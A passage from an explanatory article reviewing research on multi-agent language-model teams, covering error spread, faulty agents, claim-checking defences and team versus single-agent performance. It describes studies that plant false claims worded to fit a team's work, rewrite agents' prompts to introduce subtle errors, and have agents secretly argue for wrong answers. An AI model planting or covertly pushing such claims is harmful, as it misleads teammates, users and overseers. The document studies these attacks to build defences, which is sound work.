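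An agent that merges branches may drop a requirement that only one of them contains. At each handover, teams with merging branches lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as simple chains did. In the booking team, an agent that had to combine the programmer's summary with the reviewer's list of general rules might drop the director's exception.

Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular pattern of connections, so teams with different patterns did different tasks. They balanced the subject and complexity of the tasks, but some of the effect may still come from the tasks. They also did not test whether losing the identifier made a team's final work worse. As a remedy, they propose having the merging agent explicitly repeat every requirement it received, but they have not yet tested this.

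### When no agent may correct another

Strict roles make it clear who is responsible for each piece of work, and they prevent a reviewer from rewriting code and then approving its own version. In the enforcement experiments, quality scores were usually higher when agents overstepped their roles less, although enforcing roles with permissions brought no improvement. Letting every agent argue about everything can also spread mistakes. Mazumder and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents often gave up correct answers under the influence of others.

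The argument for letting agents report problems outside their role is that they often have knowledge their role doesn't let them use. A tester that runs on the same model as the programmer may well be able to detect that the plan is wrong. Its role can allow it to report this without allowing it to edit the plan.

Huang and colleagues tested this by adding a *Challenger*, an instruction that lets each agent question the messages it receives. They also tested an *Inspector*, an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects errors before passing them on.

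The experiments used two methods to create faulty agents. One rewrites an agent's prompt so that it still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. The other leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester when the coder was faulty.

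| Condition | No addition | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with a rewritten prompt | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

When the errors came from a rewritten prompt, the Challenger alone recovered 83% of the lost performance, and both additions together recovered 96.4%. The Challenger recovered 88% and both together recovered 93% when the errors were inserted instead. When nothing was wrong, the Challenger lowered the score from 76.2% to 74.6%, a difference of only two or three problems. These are good results for such simple changes, but a model produced the errors on purpose, and they may be easier to find than a misunderstanding that the whole team shares.

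#### Letting agents choose their roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, went further and let agents choose their own roles in one design. The agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or decided not to take part. In another design, a coordinator assigned roles and the other agents then worked in parallel.

The agents that chose their own roles did better than those with a coordinator. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average quality score was 0.875, against 0.767 with a coordinator. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, scores improved by about 12%. But in a pilot with a smaller model, agents that chose roles at the same time, without seeing each other's work, scored 0.503, against 0.640 with a coordinator, partly because several of them picked the same role.

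The advantage may have come from reading finished work rather than from choosing roles. In a separate test that compared free and fixed roles more directly, free roles raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. GLM-5 had benefited from the design in which agents also saw each other's work. Another model graded all the solutions, so the scores don't show whether the proposed plans would have worked.

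### How one error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists describe an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, whether or not it repeats the claim openly. In the next round, this probability is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))].

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the probability that a message from an agent relying on the claim convinces its reader, and δ is the probability that an agent stops relying on the claim. The first term covers agents that already relied on the claim and still do, and the second covers agents that have just started relying on it.

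The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for teams in which all agents read each other's messages. At that rate, the booking team's tester has a 37% chance of adopting a false rule it reads from the programmer. If the reviewer has also adopted the rule, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63², or 60%. If the reviewer only copied the programmer, its message adds no evidence but still makes the tester more likely to adopt the rule.

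While few agents rely on the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

βρ(A) > δ.

A is a table showing which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed messages back through the team. With four agents, ρ(A) is 3 if every agent reads every other, about 1.7 if three workers exchange messages only with a central agent, and 0 in a one-way chain.

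This threshold is less useful than it looks. Estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, meaning that agents almost never dropped the claim on their own, so practically any team with feedback would be above the threshold. A one-way chain is always below it, yet a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie, Zhu and colleagues themselves call the criterion a heuristic.

#### What happened in real frameworks

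To test the spread, the researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions in six common frameworks. In five of them, including some with a reviewer or quality-assurance role, every agent eventually relied on the notice. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains, but reached all the workers at once after a central agent adopted it.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, errors that began with that agent spread completely, while errors that began with a worker had infection rates of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

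The wording mattered too. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim into the messages, it affected the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in all but one of the settings. When they worded the claim to fit the team's normal work, it affected between 77% and 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. An honest mistake by the responsible agent may be similarly convincing, because it also has the expected form.

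Mazumder and colleagues found less spread. Their agents relied on a planted false fact in 18% to 40% of later responses, and the pattern of connections between agents made a significant difference for only one of the four models. Agents probably give more weight to instructions than to facts in their background material, which could explain part of the gap.

#### Checking claims before they spread

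Xie, Zhu and colleagues built a layer of software that checks messages between agents without changing who talks to whom. It works in four steps:

1. Split each message into individual claims.
2. Compare each claim with those already confirmed. Pass on claims that follow from them and block claims that contradict them.
3. Handle the remaining claims according to the chosen mode. The fast mode passes them on marked as uncertain, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all.
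4. Return any message with a blocked claim to its author, along with the conflicting evidence, for a limited number of rewrites.

The table compares this system with three others, averaged over three frameworks and several kinds of planted claim. Tokens are per usable, uncorrupted result.

| Method | Result free of the false claim | Result also usable | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12.7 |
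| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21.2 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30.8 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57.6 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19.9 |
| A guard that checks the route of messages | 76% | 16% | 13.3 |

The two outside guards often kept the false claim out of the result by stopping the team from finishing. The same problem arises when a developer isolates a compromised agent. Fast claim checking achieved most of the benefit and used little more than a third as many tokens as the strict mode. The fast mode did worst in a framework with a central agent, where 58% of runs were free of the false claim.

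Detecting false claims made little difference unless the defence also blocked them. Without the blocking step, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The system checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A booking team would need a similar reference, most naturally the customer's notes. If the checker had only the programmer's summary, it could confirm the same false rule as the other agents.

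### Which structures limit the damage

Huang and colleagues compared three team structures, each represented by two existing systems. They tested the systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

| Structure | Systems | Average loss with one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
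| Flat: agents discuss the work as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical: agents discuss the work under a higher-level agent | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

The hierarchical teams lost the least performance with both models and both ways of creating faulty agents. (Their losses are given as 12.1% and 9.2% in the paper's conclusion, and there is no explanation of how these figures fit with the 5.5%.) Losses were largest in programming, at 22.6%, and smallest in translation, at 4.7%.

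Something other than the hierarchy may have protected these teams. In MAD, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still sees another answer. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage partly to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of an answer. The linear and flat groups also each included a system tested only on programming, the most vulnerable task, which may have widened the gap.

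The faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was never the one at the top, so these results don't contradict the finding that errors from a central agent spread everywhere. A hierarchy can keep a worker's mistake from spreading if the central agent compares the worker's output with something else, but it offers little protection against the central agent's own mistakes.

A small study by Osimi and Khoriaty provides some evidence that redundancy helps. In teams of GPT-4o mini agents answering multiple-choice science questions, some agents secretly argued for wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most 6 points as long as the honest agents outnumbered them. But the questions were easy, since a single agent answered 90% of them correctly. The agents also all worked on the same question, whereas a team with one programmer has no second programmer to outvote a rogue one.

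Redundant agents are much less useful when their answers aren't compared. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams whose agents worked separately, with software that only joined their answers. These teams succeeded in 37.0% of tasks, against 46.6% for single agents. The paper also reports that such teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure refers to extra work estimated from the logs, not to wrong results. The teams' failure rate was about 1.2 times that of single agents (63.0% against 53.4%).

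### A team against one agent with the same budget

A team usually writes much more text than a single agent, so it may do better only because it uses more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to control for this by giving teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total number of working steps. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, five setups (a single agent and four team structures) and six sets of tasks. The last two columns show the relative change in success with the best and worst team structures.

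| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a Minecraft environment | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations before an orchestrator combined their findings. In the planning tasks, however, each action depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages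 used up part of the budget. Such a team can do worse than a single agent even if no agent goes rogue.

The researchers suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds in about 45% of tasks, but this is a rough guide at best. In the office tasks, the best team still gained slightly even though single agents were well above that level. One team structure lost 19% in the command-line tasks, where single agents were below it. The command-line and software results also rest on only 20 tasks per combination.

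The budgets may not have been equal either. The paper says they were, but it also reports that teams with an orchestrator had almost the same overall success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This implies that those teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of the teams' gains could therefore come from extra computation, which also makes their losses more striking.

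#### Equal thinking on questions with several steps

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the number of tokens the models spent on reasoning. They also give a theoretical argument for preferring one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full information available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team produces from C. A result called the data processing inequality then says that

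I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The reason is simple. An agent with all the information could write the same messages itself and then draw the same conclusion from them, so the best possible single agent can't do worse.

Real models fall short of this ideal because they can overlook facts in long or cluttered material. A team that filters such material could do better than a single agent. The argument also assumes that the single agent has access to everything the team has, so it doesn't apply if company rules prevent one agent from seeing both the customer's notes and the production system.

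Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. One of their teams had an agent that extracted facts, a sceptic and two solvers, and another agent combined their outputs. With a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and this team averaged 36.5%. The other four kinds of team also averaged less than the single agents. With 100 tokens, the role-based team averaged 36.3% and single agents averaged 29.0%, but the researchers consider that budget too small for useful reasoning.

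An exception occurred at a budget of 500 tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60.0% of one set of questions correctly as a single agent, while two kinds of team reached 66.0%. The researchers found that a single call to a Gemini model often produced far less visible reasoning than its budget allowed. A team makes several calls, so in practice the teams may have reasoned more than the single agent.

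#### Adding more agents

Coordination also takes more resources in larger teams. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, while total use kept rising as the team grew. Dochkina saw no significant change in quality between 64 and 256 agents on simple tasks, but about 45% of the 256 agents chose not to take part.

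### Choosing what to change

A developer can start by giving one agent the booking team's total budget and all its information, tools and instructions. If the agent does as well as the team on the developer's own tasks, there is little reason to keep the team. Single agents are especially promising when each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft tasks.

If the team does better overall but two of its agents mostly send each other information the recipient already has, it makes sense to test merging their roles next. For example, the programmer could also write the plan. The reviewer should remain separate if its independent check catches real errors.

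Changing who reports to whom makes sense when a requirement appears in one agent's messages but is missing from a later agent's work. For example, the booking team's tester could receive the customer's notes directly instead of the programmer's summary. If the central agent's mistakes regularly reach everyone, another agent should be able to see the original information and raise objections.

Adding a second agent in the same role is promising when repeated runs of that role produce different mistakes. A second programmer, for example, could write its own version for the reviewer to compare with the first. If all the runs make the same mistake, another copy of the model will probably make it too, and the money is better spent on an outside check, such as tests based on the customer's notes.

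Monitoring the agents is worthwhile when roles are clear, the necessary information reaches every agent, and runs still fail because an agent does something it shouldn't. A monitor for that behaviour can be useful if correcting the agent's action usually rescues the failed runs.
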